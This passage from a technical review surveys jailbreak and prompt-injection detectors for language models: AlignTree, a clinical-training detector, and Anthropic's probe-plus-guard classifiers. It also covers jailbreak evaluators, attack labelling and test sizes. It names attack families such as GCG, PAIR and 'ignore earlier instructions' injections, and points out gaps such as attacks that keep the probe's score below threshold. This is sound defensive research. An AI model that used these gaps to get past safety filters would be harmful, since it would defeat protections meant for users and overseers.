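The first round uses plain harmful requests from five public collections, and harmless instructions from a collection called Alpaca:

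1. At each layer, and at several token positions, average the activations over the harmful requests and subtract the average over the harmless ones. Each difference is a candidate for the refusal direction.
2. Keep the candidate with the greatest effect on refusals. Removing it from the activations should make the model refuse less, and adding it should make the model refuse more.
3. Train a support vector machine at every layer for each of eight token positions, the first three and the last five of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 256 machines. Keep the 16 that are most accurate on validation data.
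4. Fit a sigmoid curve to each machine's output, so that it becomes a probability between 0 and 1.

The second round trains the random forest on different prompts. The attacks are PAIR and AutoDAN prompts and harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The benign examples are further Alpaca instructions and prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful. The two rounds together take about three minutes on a single graphics processor for the largest models, but a developer has to repeat them for every protected model.

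Goren and colleagues choose AlignTree's threshold by maximising a variant of the F2 score that counts a false alarm 25 times as much as a missed attack. Alon and Kamfonas counted a missed attack four times as much as a false alarm. The same trained combiner would therefore catch fewer attacks under AlignTree's rule than under Alon and Kamfonas's, so part of any difference in catch rates reflects the developers' priorities rather than the signals.

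The forest's accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B was 98.9% on held-out prompts from the same sources as its training data. Goren and colleagues then measured how often attacks on nine models produced a harmful answer, with and without the detector. They used new PAIR and AutoDAN prompts, along with two sets that are not in the forest's training data. MalwareGen is a set of requests for malicious code, and PromptInject contains prompts that tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Each cell gives the attack success rate in per cent without the detector and then with it.

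| Protected model | PAIR | AutoDAN | MalwareGen | PromptInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51 → 6 | 48 → 0 | 91 → 4 | 50 → 41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37 → 14 | 29 → 0 | 32 → 1 | 56 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 → 14 | 14 → 0 | 43 → 6 | 58 → 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 → 6 | 1 → 0 | 32 → 20 | 36 → 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19 → 10 | 1 → 0 | 16 → 12 | 28 → 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 9 → 5 | 43 → 18 |
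| Gemma-3-1B | 35 → 23 | 8 → 1 | 37 → 30 | 39 → 40 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36 → 13 | 16 → 0 | 31 → 29 | 54 → 55 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36 → 10 | 6 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 50 → 40 |

The first row suggests that the forest stops the attacks it was trained on and misses PromptInject because its training data included none. This is only an inference, since Goren and colleagues did not retrain the forest with PromptInject included. The other rows support it only partly. For the six Llama and Gemma models together, the success rate falls by 53% for PAIR, 29% for MalwareGen and 24% for PromptInject, so the forest does better on the familiar attack. For the three Qwen models, the rate falls by 73%, 93% and 67%, respectively. The fall is larger for MalwareGen than for PAIR, although the forest was trained on PAIR and not on MalwareGen.

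PromptInject was absent from the training data, but it is also a different kind of attack from those included. A PAIR prompt disguises a harmful request, and the forest's signals come from classifiers that learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A command to drop earlier instructions may not look much like a harmful request inside the model. The forest never saw MalwareGen prompts either, but they are harmful requests much like those in the first round of training. Separating the effect of an attack's absence from the effect of its type would require a held-out-family test, in which the same family is in the training data in one run and left out in another.

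Attack success rates also don't show how many prompts the detector blocked, because blocking an attack that would have failed anyway doesn't change the rate. Processing time gives some indication, since the model writes no answer to a blocked prompt. Qwen2.5-7B took 81 seconds to process a hundred PromptInject prompts without the detector and 4 seconds with it, so the detector apparently blocked nearly all of them. Gemma-3-4B took about 110 seconds either way, which suggests that the detector blocked almost none. The paper does not explain why the same method, trained on the same kind of data, led to opposite results on the two models.

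AlignTree was also tested on SAA, the suffix attack that perplexity detected well and a linear probe missed entirely in Tehabsim and colleagues' comparison. SAA prompts are not among the forest's listed training data either. Of 39 SAA prompts, only four or five succeeded on each of three models without a detector, and none succeeded with AlignTree. Processing times again fell by more than 90%, so the forest probably blocked most of the 39, not only the few that worked. Goren and colleagues call this an adaptive attack. They describe a search for prompts that make the protected model comply, but they do not say that it also tried to lower the forest's score, which would have made the test harder.

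AlignTree did not raise the refusal rate for any model on any of the four sets of benign prompts. This was an easy test for false alarms, because the prompts were questions on common sense and school science, which are easy to tell apart from attacks. A chemistry student's question about toxic gases would be more informative, as would a sample of real traffic.

For Gemma-3-4B, a forest with only the support vector machines' scores led to refusals of every harmless question in all four sets. Adding the projections on the refusal direction removed all these false alarms, but the resulting forest stopped hardly any MalwareGen or PromptInject attacks. Goren and colleagues note that the detector depends on how well the protected model already recognises harmful requests. They use this to explain why the projections alone did so little for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

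Other methods can detect PromptInject. In the same experiments, AutoDefense, a defence in which three language-model agents judge a response, kept PromptInject's success rate at 5% or below on every model. AutoDefense took 344 seconds per hundred prompts on Qwen2.5-0.5B, while AlignTree took 25 seconds. AlignTree is much faster because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway, but it can only use the information in those activations.

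### Ratings of tone and relevance

The clinical-training detector combines signals that people can also produce by rating messages. Nguyen and colleagues had 2,302 messages from 158 student conversations. Two annotators labelled each message as a jailbreak or not. Six annotators also rated every message on four scales, such as ethical behaviour, which runs from dangerous to safe. The four language models that supply these signals learned to predict the average ratings, so that new messages would not need human raters.

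These predictions are rough, accounting for 50% to 61% of the variance in the human ratings, depending on the scale. Because human ratings also exist for the test messages, Nguyen and colleagues could fit the same seven algorithms to those ratings and measure how much accuracy is lost by using predictions instead. The table gives the total number of mistakes (missed jailbreaks plus false alarms) on the 281 test messages.

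| Algorithm | Mistakes with predicted ratings | Mistakes with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 49 | 18 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 30 | 16 |
| Random forest | 28 | 20 |
| LightGBM | 34 | 21 |
| XGBoost | 32 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 18 |
| Naive Bayes | 29 | 17 |

Apart from the plain decision tree, switching between the six other algorithms changes the total number of mistakes by at most six. Switching from predicted to human ratings removes eight to fourteen mistakes for each of those six, and 31 for the decision tree. For logistic regression, most of the improvement is in false alarms, which drop from 22 to 10, while jailbreaks caught rise only from 52 to 53. The test set is small, and the human ratings may have an unfair advantage if some of the raters also assigned the labels. But every algorithm improved with human ratings, so a developer of a similar system would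 probably gain more from better signals than from a better learning algorithm.

Better ratings would not catch every jailbreak, because some look normal on all four scales. A student who tells the simulator to "listen to his forehead" is polite and on topic, but the instruction makes no medical sense. Another student politely asks for the answer instead of working it out, which defeats the purpose of the exercise. None of the scales measures medical sense or whether the student is following the exercise, so the combiner lacks a signal that would expose these messages, as with the hand-written jailbreaks in Alon and Kamfonas's data.

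Other mistakes come from the labels. A doctor might well ask whether the patient often gets disoriented, but the annotators marked that question as a jailbreak. They marked some rowdy banter as harmless, but the detector flagged it. A combiner trained on such labels copies their inconsistencies, and a test scored against those labels counts some reasonable decisions as errors.

The paper's precision figures give a misleading picture of how the detector performs on new conversations. Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, is 92% for logistic regression in cross-validation but only 70% on the test set. Much of this drop occurs because jailbreaks were less common in the test set. The published scores imply that about half of the training messages were jailbreaks, compared with 22% of the test messages. If the true-positive and false-positive rates stayed at their cross-validation values,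 that change alone would lower precision to about 77%. Precision would be lower still in a class where students rarely attempt jailbreaks.

The reported AUROC is 0.97 in cross-validation and 0.88 on the test data, but the two figures are not comparable. The cross-validation figures measure how well the scores rank messages. The test figures equal the average of the share of jailbreaks caught and the share of harmless messages passed, so they measure yes-or-no decisions at one threshold.

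The paper provides direct evidence about supervised combiners, but only on mild jailbreaks. Its examples show students joking, drifting off topic or looking for shortcuts, and none resembles the output of an attack algorithm such as GCG or PAIR. A combiner that detects rudeness and irrelevance could easily miss a polite, relevant message optimised to get past it.

### A probe and a guard model

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., ICLR 2026) is the only one of these detectors with published results from a commercial product's traffic. It protects Claude, Anthropic's language model, against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its guard model is a smaller Claude model, Haiku 4.5, with extra training for this task. Like the first Constitutional Classifiers, it learns from synthetic examples based on a written list of what Claude may and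 may not discuss.

The main reason for adding a probe was cost. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running the model by about 25%. A probe costs almost nothing because it reuses Claude's activations. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the two work together as follows:

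1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing its answer.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the guard model never runs. This was the case for about 94.5% of traffic.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the guard model reads the prompt and the answer so far.
4. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the guard model's, and stops the answer if the sum exceeds a second threshold.

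The scores in the last step are log odds, which logistic regression adds up. Suppose the probe estimates the probability of harm at 88%, a log odds of 2, and the guard model estimates it at 27%, a log odds of −1. The weighted sum is 0.65, or a probability of 66%, so the probe's score outweighs the guard model's. If the guard model's log odds were −4 instead, the sum would fall to −0.7, or 33%.

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe and the guard model on labelled exchanges, but they give the weights, 0.55 and 0.45, without reporting a fitting procedure. The rule has the form of a logistic regression with two inputs, so a developer could fit the weights from labelled data. Fitting them would probably help little, since equal weights also came close to the best result in their experiments. When two signals measure the same thing on the same scale and are about equally good, a supervised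 combiner has hardly anything to learn. It would have more to learn if a raw measurement such as perplexity were added.

The two-stage design also means that the guard model can't catch an attack that keeps the probe's score below the first threshold, even one it would easily have detected. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the first threshold low. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the guard model, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so roughly 99 out of 100 exchanges that reached the guard model were allowed through.

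### How the probe learns to score unfinished answers

Unlike a prompt classifier, a probe that runs during an answer must produce a score after every token, so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway. But each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, and many harmful exchanges open with a harmless paragraph. The usual cross-entropy loss would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless, which would push it towards false alarms.

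Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They average the probe's log odds over 16 consecutive tokens, so one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. They also weight each position's contribution to the loss by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged log odds at token *t*. A position with an average of 4 has about 400 times the weight of one with an average of −2. In a harmful exchange, the positions that already look harmful dominate the loss, and the harmless opening hardly matters. In a harmless exchange, any position that looks harmful gets a heavy weight, so the probe learns to avoid confident false alarms. Each change improved the probe, and using both worked best. Reading all of Claude's layers also worked better than reading a few. These findings concern the probe on its own, not the combination.

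### Why different mistakes help

Averaging two scores removes part of the error in each. If both errors have variance *v* and their correlation is ρ, the error of the average has variance

$$\frac{v(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging reduces the variance by only 5% when the correlation is 0.9, but by 25% when it is 0.5. With less random error, fewer attacks fall below the threshold by chance at the same false-positive rate.

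Cunningham and colleagues tested several pairs of detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to obtain information about weapons. They set every threshold so that 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, would be refused. The probe alone let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, slightly more than the Haiku-based guard model did. Combining the two worked substantially better than using either alone. Pairing the guard model with a second one about a third of its size helped only modestly. The probe is also less correlated with the guard model than the smaller model is, which fits the explanation from averaging.

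The probe and the guard model were trained on examples from the same distribution, so the differences in their mistakes must come mostly from how they work. The probe reads the activations of the model under attack, while the guard model reads the text with a different network. But the correlation was measured on one collection of attacks, and a kind of attack missing from the shared training data could still get past both.

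The test is also less demanding than it may appear, because different people often find the same tricks. Cunningham and colleagues used exchanges from red-teamers who had not contributed to the training data, so the detectors could not recognise a person's style or repeated prompts. But whole attack families were not held out, so the result provides little evidence about attacks of a kind that nobody had used before.

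On the same exchanges, the two-stage arrangement let fewer attacks succeed than the guard model alone and used about a hundredth of the computation. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the guard models did.

### Results from red-teaming and live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues also paid red-teamers to attack four complete systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The table shows the extra computation each system needs, with the oldest design set at 100.

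| System | Extra computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard models for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One guard model that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small guard model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard model combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

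The final system clearly saves compute, using about an eighth as much as the one with two guard models. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic puts the total at about 1% of the compute used to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The evidence for better protection is weaker. The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is very uncertain because it is based on one vulnerability. If the system were no safer than the oldest design, red-teamers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but even so they would have found one or none about one time in nine. If it were no safer than the system with two guard models, the average would be less than two, so the results don't show which of those two systems is safer. The test conditions also changed, since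 red-teamers received sample questions and larger rewards for attacks that worked across many questions when testing the last two systems, and the final system protected a newer version of Claude.

No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that got it to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The bounty programme may have missed one, however. For the system with two guard models, no participant had found an attack that got it to answer every question in about as much detail as an unprotected model would, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

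Adding the probe did not reduce false alarms. The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic, somewhat more than the two systems before it. Anthropic describes this figure as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but most of that drop came before the probe was added.

Anthropic also argues that a probe is harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its internal representations. This seems plausible for Claude, because users cannot see its activations. It is less certain for open models, where attackers can optimise a prompt directly against the activations, as Zhang and colleagues did with HiddenDetect.

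## The labelled attacks and benign prompts a combiner needs

The detectors described so far all learned from examples labelled as attacks, but the label covered anything from GCG suffixes to medical students drifting off topic. A combiner learns to detect whatever is labelled an attack, so the developer has to decide what counts as one before collecting data.

### What a label can mean

An attack label can mean that the user intended an attack, that the prompt follows a known attack method, or that the model gave harmful help. These three definitions often give the same prompt different labels, as in the invented cases below.

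| Prompt | User intended an attack | Known attack method | Model gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with a GCG suffix, which the model refuses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Researcher pastes a "Do Anything Now" prompt and asks why it works | No | Yes | No |
| Undisguised harmful request, which a poorly trained model answers | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Harmful request in a new kind of disguise, which works | Yes | No | Yes |

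Labelling prompts by intent comes closest to NIST's definition, but nobody can observe intent, so annotators have to guess it from the text. Labelling by method takes the least work, because anyone who runs an attack program knows that its output is an attack. However, this approach mislabels a researcher's question as an attack and overlooks attacks disguised in a new way.

If prompts are labelled by whether they worked, the labels depend on the protected model. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) used prompts from Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a request, such as odd capitals and scrambled letters, until one version works. One set contained 1,000 prompts that had worked on Llama-3-8B, and another had 1,000 that had failed. Both came from the same random process, so signals such as perplexity are probably similar in the two sets. Outcome labels would mark the failures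 as benign, and a combiner trained on them would learn that scrambled text is often harmless. The labels would also go out of date whenever the developer updated the model.

Outcome labels can also make attacks very rare in the data. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses submissions to LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which participants tried to hijack an email assistant. The assistant carried out the attacker's whole plan in only 0.8% of submissions in the first phase and 0.3% in the second. If only these submissions were labelled as attacks, a detector that never raised an alarm would be over 99% accurate.

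The opposite error occurs when a model gives a harmful answer without any jailbreak and labelling by outcome marks the prompt as an attack anyway. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found inputs that drew toxic answers only because the model was poorly aligned.

Method or intent labels are therefore usually better for a combiner that screens prompts, while outcome labels suit a detector that also reads the answers. Outcomes also help check generated attacks, since rewriting a request sometimes destroys its meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Anthropic's first such classifiers, recommends testing generated attacks on a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. If even that model gives no harmful answer, the attack is probably broken. An attack that fails against the protected model may still be intact, because the model may simply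 have resisted it.

### Automated judges

Outcome labels require someone to read the answers. People are slow and expensive, so researchers usually give the job to an automated judge, called an evaluator. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human judgments:

- HarmBench is a Llama 2 model with extra training for the task.
- JailbreakBench asks a general-purpose model for a single verdict.
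- JailbreakRadar asks whether the answer adds content, offers or shows willingness to offer what the attacker wanted, and stays relevant.
- StrongReject gives refusals a zero and rates other answers for how convincing and specific they are.
- JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.
- JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the answer, then judges whether they fully answer the request.

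All the procedures except HarmBench used the same judge model, a version of Qwen without safety restrictions, so that differences in the results would come from the procedures themselves.

One of the two test sets, JailbreakQR, has 400 answers from four models under five kinds of attack. Three annotators marked each answer as a failure, a partial success or a success, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. JADES agreed with the annotators on 92.3% of the answers, StrongReject on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. Some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes, since the annotators also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

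Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present the other set, JailMeter-Eva, in *JailMeter*. They ran 11 attack methods on 60 harmful questions, removed the answers that contained refusal phrases, and labelled 330 of GPT-4o mini's answers. Only 73 counted as successful, because the label required a complete answer to the original question. If they had labelled every prompt produced by an attack method as an attack, all 330 would have counted.

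Both papers tested evaluators on JailMeter-Eva, with different judge models. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages. The Qwen rows are Mu's results, and the GPT-4o mini rows are Huang and colleagues'.

| Evaluator | Judge model | Successful attacks recognised | Failed attacks called successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | Qwen | 67 of 73 | 10 of 257 |
| StrongReject | Qwen | 65 of 73 | 15 of 257 |
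| JailbreakBench | Qwen | 55 of 73 | 30 of 257 |
| JailMeter | GPT-4o mini | 69 of 73 | 5 of 257 |
| StrongReject | GPT-4o mini | 18 of 70 | 8 of 244 |
| JailbreakRadar | GPT-4o mini | 72 of 73 | 233 of 257 |

JailbreakBench's accuracy here is 85.5%, only 7.6 points above the 77.9% that calling every answer a failure would give. More than a third of the successes it reported were failures according to the human labels.

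StrongReject recognised most of the successes with one judge model and about a quarter with the other. The choice of judge model can evidently matter as much as the procedure, although the two papers may have set StrongReject up differently. JailbreakRadar did poorly partly because it defines success differently, counting a partial answer or mere willingness to help as success. Each dataset comes from a group that developed one of the evaluators, so it could favour that group's definition of success. JADES still did best on both datasets in Mu's comparison. Both datasets are in English and fairly small, so a developer who wants to use an evaluator's verdicts as labels should first check a few hundred of them by hand.

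### What label errors do

Random label errors do less damage than one might expect. Suppose that a share *a* of benign prompts wrongly carry the attack label, a share *b* of attacks wrongly carry the benign label, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the signals. If *p* is the true probability that a prompt with certain signal values is an attack, the probability that it carries the attack label is

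$$p'=(1-b)\,p+a\,(1-p)=a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

As long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, *p′* rises with *p*, so a flexible enough combiner would still learn to rank prompts correctly, though it would need more examples. Labelling errors would distort the test results more. If a tenth of the "attacks" in the test set were really harmless, a perfect detector would appear to have a TPR of 90%.

Systematic errors are worse, because a combiner learns them as if they were correct. If an evaluator counts an eager tone as real help, most of its errors will be on attacks that produce that tone, perhaps role-play prompts. The combiner would then overestimate how strongly the signals typical of role-play indicate a successful attack, and more data with the same errors would not correct this.

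### Where labelled attacks come from

Public benchmarks are the easiest source, but some contain no jailbreaks in the strict sense. According to *Behind the Mask* (2025), the 520 prompts in AdvBench mostly state their harmful purpose openly, and so do many of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. A detector trained on these alone would learn to recognise harmful subjects rather than disguises. Larger collections include disguised requests too. WildJailbreak has plain and disguised versions of harmful and harmless requests, and *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* trained its classifier on 30,000 plain and 6,000 disguised examples from that collection.

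Developers often pool several datasets. For *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) assembled 18,701 jailbreaks, 2,100 prompt injections (attempts to hijack an application's instructions) and 10,136 benign prompts. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. After he merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks and five only benign prompts, so any feature that reveals which dataset a prompt came from also helps predict its label.

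Developers can also generate attacks by running known methods. Huang and colleagues applied nine methods to AdvBench's 520 requests and sent the results, along with the original requests, to two models, which gave 10,400 prompt-answer pairs. *PromptShield* (2025) adds published injection techniques to ordinary application inputs and also includes attacks people have used in practice. When developers generate examples, they know each one's attack family. But an existing program can only produce the kinds of attack it was written for.

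Human red-teamers can invent new attacks. A bounty programme for Anthropic's first classifiers invited 405 people, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them actively took part. They spent roughly 4,700 hours, submitted 113 jailbreak reports and earned $95,000 in bounties. That is very little data for training a large text classifier, but it could be useful for fitting or testing a small combiner. The attacks in the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading, by rewording questions until they seemed harmless or by producing very long answers. Such prompts may need different labels from attacks that keep their harmful purpose.

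Production traffic consists of the prompts users actually send, but few of them are attacks. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, finding 500 attacks means reviewing about half a million prompts. Reviewing only the prompts an existing detector has flagged takes much less work, but the dataset then leaves out the attacks the detector missed. Privacy may also limit the use of real conversations. Sharma and colleagues collected benign training examples from contractors rather than users, but measured refusals on a sample of real traffic.

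### Training data from a written constitution

Synthetic data avoids much of this collecting. Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution, a list in plain English of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The harmless ones include school chemistry, common medications and household products. The list becomes training data in several steps:

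1. A helpful-only model writes requests for every category.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to these requests.
3. Another prompted model removes accidental refusals.
4. An augmentation step makes further versions of the examples. It translates and paraphrases them, changes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), adds known jailbreak techniques, and combines several of these changes.

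Because the developer knows which category a request came from, nobody has to label each new version by hand. When the policy changes, the developer can edit the list and generate new data. This works only if augmentation preserves a request's meaning. Sharma and colleagues checked this for their test attacks by comparing how a helpful-only model answered the original and changed requests, and discarded versions whose answers had too little in common with the answers to the originals.

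A model also wrote new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. These attacks helped train the classifiers in the bounty programme, but not a later version. Some of the supposedly benign prompts from this process were so close to the harmful categories that they made the labels noisy.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku on different-sized subsets of the data and measured each classifier's true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Larger subsets produced substantially better classifiers. In a separate experiment, they used a quarter of the training data and varied the number of augmentation techniques. More techniques generally helped too, which suggests that variety matters as well as the number of examples.

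The test data included 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques that the augmentation had not used. The classifier that was given only the model's answers, not the prompts, did better on these attacks than on ones that used familiar techniques. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar jailbreaks made the model's answers worse and therefore more suspicious. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a prompt classifier handles new attacks. All these experiments used large text classifiers, and a combiner with a handful of weights would probably stop benefiting from more data much sooner.

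### Benign prompts that resemble attacks

If the benign examples are all recipes and homework questions, a detector can separate them from attacks using crude clues. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that guard models had learned to associate words such as "ignore" with prompt injection, and two of them flagged a harmless sentence containing "ignore". The paper introduced NotInject, a set of benign prompts with such trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%.

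A low false-alarm rate on such a set is reassuring only if the detector also catches attacks. ShieldGemma raised no false alarms on NotInject, but when Rao and colleagues tested its smallest version on their own data, it caught only 4.6% of the attacks. Their text classifier caught 96.5%, at an FPR of 13%. They had manually removed benign prompts that might resemble attacks, so its FPR on real traffic could well be higher.

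Hard benign examples can also raise the TPR. Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifiers without data from the harmless categories but kept a general pool of benign conversations. Including the harmless categories improved robustness by over 40%. The gain probably comes from a lower threshold, which is possible once ordinary chemistry questions no longer get high scores. Leaving out any one of harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects, or harmful requests unrelated to chemistry made the classifiers worse. The last group counted as benign because these classifiers were meant to detect only chemical-weapons content.

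Even with this training, the finished classifiers flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions from the GPQA test, compared with 1.5% of the easier ones in MMLU. A general benign test set would probably contain too few graduate-level chemistry questions to show the problem.

A combiner needs hard benign examples for each of its signals, such as code for perplexity and novels about murder for a guard model. Examples that set off two signals at once, such as a chemistry question full of formulas, are especially valuable because a combiner treats agreement between signals as strong evidence of an attack. These examples need not take much work to write. *CAPTURE* (2025) used GPT-4o to write benign prompts with trigger words, with 339 for training and 171 for validation and testing. But the prompts should be clearly harmless to a careful reader, or their benign labels will be errors.

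### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 40% of the test attacks have a close copy in the training set, and the detector catches all of these but only 60% of the rest. Its measured TPR is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%, although it will catch only 60% of new attacks.

AdvBench contains many near-duplicate prompts. *Intent Laundering* (2026) measured the similarity between these prompts on a scale where 1 means identical. At a cut-off of 0.95, over 45% were nearly identical to another prompt. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gap is very large, even allowing for the fact that mathematics problems cover more varied subjects than harmful requests do.

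Rao and colleagues made sure that no prompt appeared in both their training and test sets, and they conclude that their results reflect performance on unseen attacks. Removing exact copies doesn't ensure this, because the same request can still appear in both sets as a paraphrase or with a different suffix. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) checked for overlap by looking for shared sequences of 13 tokens and by comparing embeddings to find paraphrases. AdvBench had little overlap on the first check, but the second found close matches in the training data for about 15% of its prompts, three times the paper's limit.

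Developers who build their own dataset can avoid such overlap by keeping related prompts in the same part of the data, as in stacking. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) put each harmful question to 16 models using several attack techniques and kept all the answers to that question together.

Datasets with different names may not be independent either. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained its detector on one public dataset and tested it on 200 prompts from another collection. The training jailbreaks came from that same collection, so the test provides little evidence of how well the detector works on jailbreaks from elsewhere, even if no prompt appears in both sets.

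Duplicates inflate a small combiner's test score less than a probe's, unless one of the combiner's signals is such a probe.

### How many examples are enough to fit the weights?

A small combiner may need surprisingly few. In the earlier two-signal example, high perplexity fires on 90% of suffix attacks and 5% of benign prompts, and logistic regression gives it a weight of 5.14. The uncertainty in that weight depends on how many labelled examples fall into each of four groups, namely attacks and benign prompts on which the signal does or does not fire. With counts *n*₁ to *n*₄, the standard error is approximately

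$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}+\frac{1}{n_3}+\frac{1}{n_4}}$$

With 100 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, the signal is expected to flag 90 attacks and 50 benign prompts. The standard error of its log odds ratio is 0.36, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.4 to 5.9. Ten times as much data narrows the interval to about 4.9 to 5.4, which would hardly change any decisions. Weak or overlapping signals need more examples, as do trees that have to learn interactions, but a few hundred varied attacks are a reasonable starting point for about five signals.

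An activation probe has far more freedom than a combiner to fit its training data. A linear classifier with *d* inputs can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to *d* + 1 examples, unless the examples line up in special ways. That is six prompts for a combiner of five signals and 4,097 for a probe with 4,096 activations, so a perfect score on 4,097 training prompts would be no evidence that the probe had learned anything. Regularisation reduces the problem, and probes can work with less data than this suggests, but developers still tend to use a lot. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector that reads a model's internal activations for both text and images, used about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples for training, and a further 15,000 benign and 5,000 malicious examples for choosing settings and thresholds. Fitting a combiner of SALLIE's score and perplexity would take only a few hundred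 more.

Neither calculation accounts for attack families that are absent from the data. A million GCG prompts would fix the weight on perplexity very precisely but provide no information about role-play attacks. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a text classifier on types of jailbreak excluded from its training data. Performance fell most on "ethical appeal" prompts, the type whose meaning differed most from the others, although some of the variation between types is due to differences in the amount of training data. For a small combiner, a hundred attacks from each of ten families would probably be more useful than ten thousand from one.

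### How many examples a test needs

Testing a combiner can take more examples than fitting it. Alon and Kamfonas's combiner caught none of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks in its test set, but its true TPR on such prompts need not be zero. If the TPR is *q* and the prompts are independent, the probability of missing all 23 is (1 − *q*)²³. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$q=1-0.05^{1/23}\approx 0.12$$

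The result is therefore compatible with a TPR of up to about 12%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 attacks with no detections, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. These numbers apply to each family separately, so testing twelve families with 59 attacks each would take 708 attacks.

False-positive rates need larger samples because operators want them to be so low. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%, a detector with no false alarms has to pass *n* benign prompts, where

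$$0.999^{\,n}\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}994.2$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate (FPR) is below 0.1% requires 2,995 benign prompts if it flags none of them, and about 4,700 if it flags one. NotInject has only 339 prompts, so even a detector that flags none of them could have an FPR of nearly 0.9% on prompts of that kind.

The benign prompts also have to be a random sample of the traffic the detector will face, and the operator has to fix the threshold before seeing them. Near-duplicates also weaken this result. If the 3,000 prompts are 300 questions with ten wordings each, and the detector treats all ten alike, the test contains only 300 independent observations and can rule out an FPR above 1% rather than above 0.1%.

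## How training composition and the threshold decide which attacks are caught

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% may sound accurate, but most of its alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 benign prompts. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are genuine, a precision of about 8%. If a share π of all prompts are attacks, then

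$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

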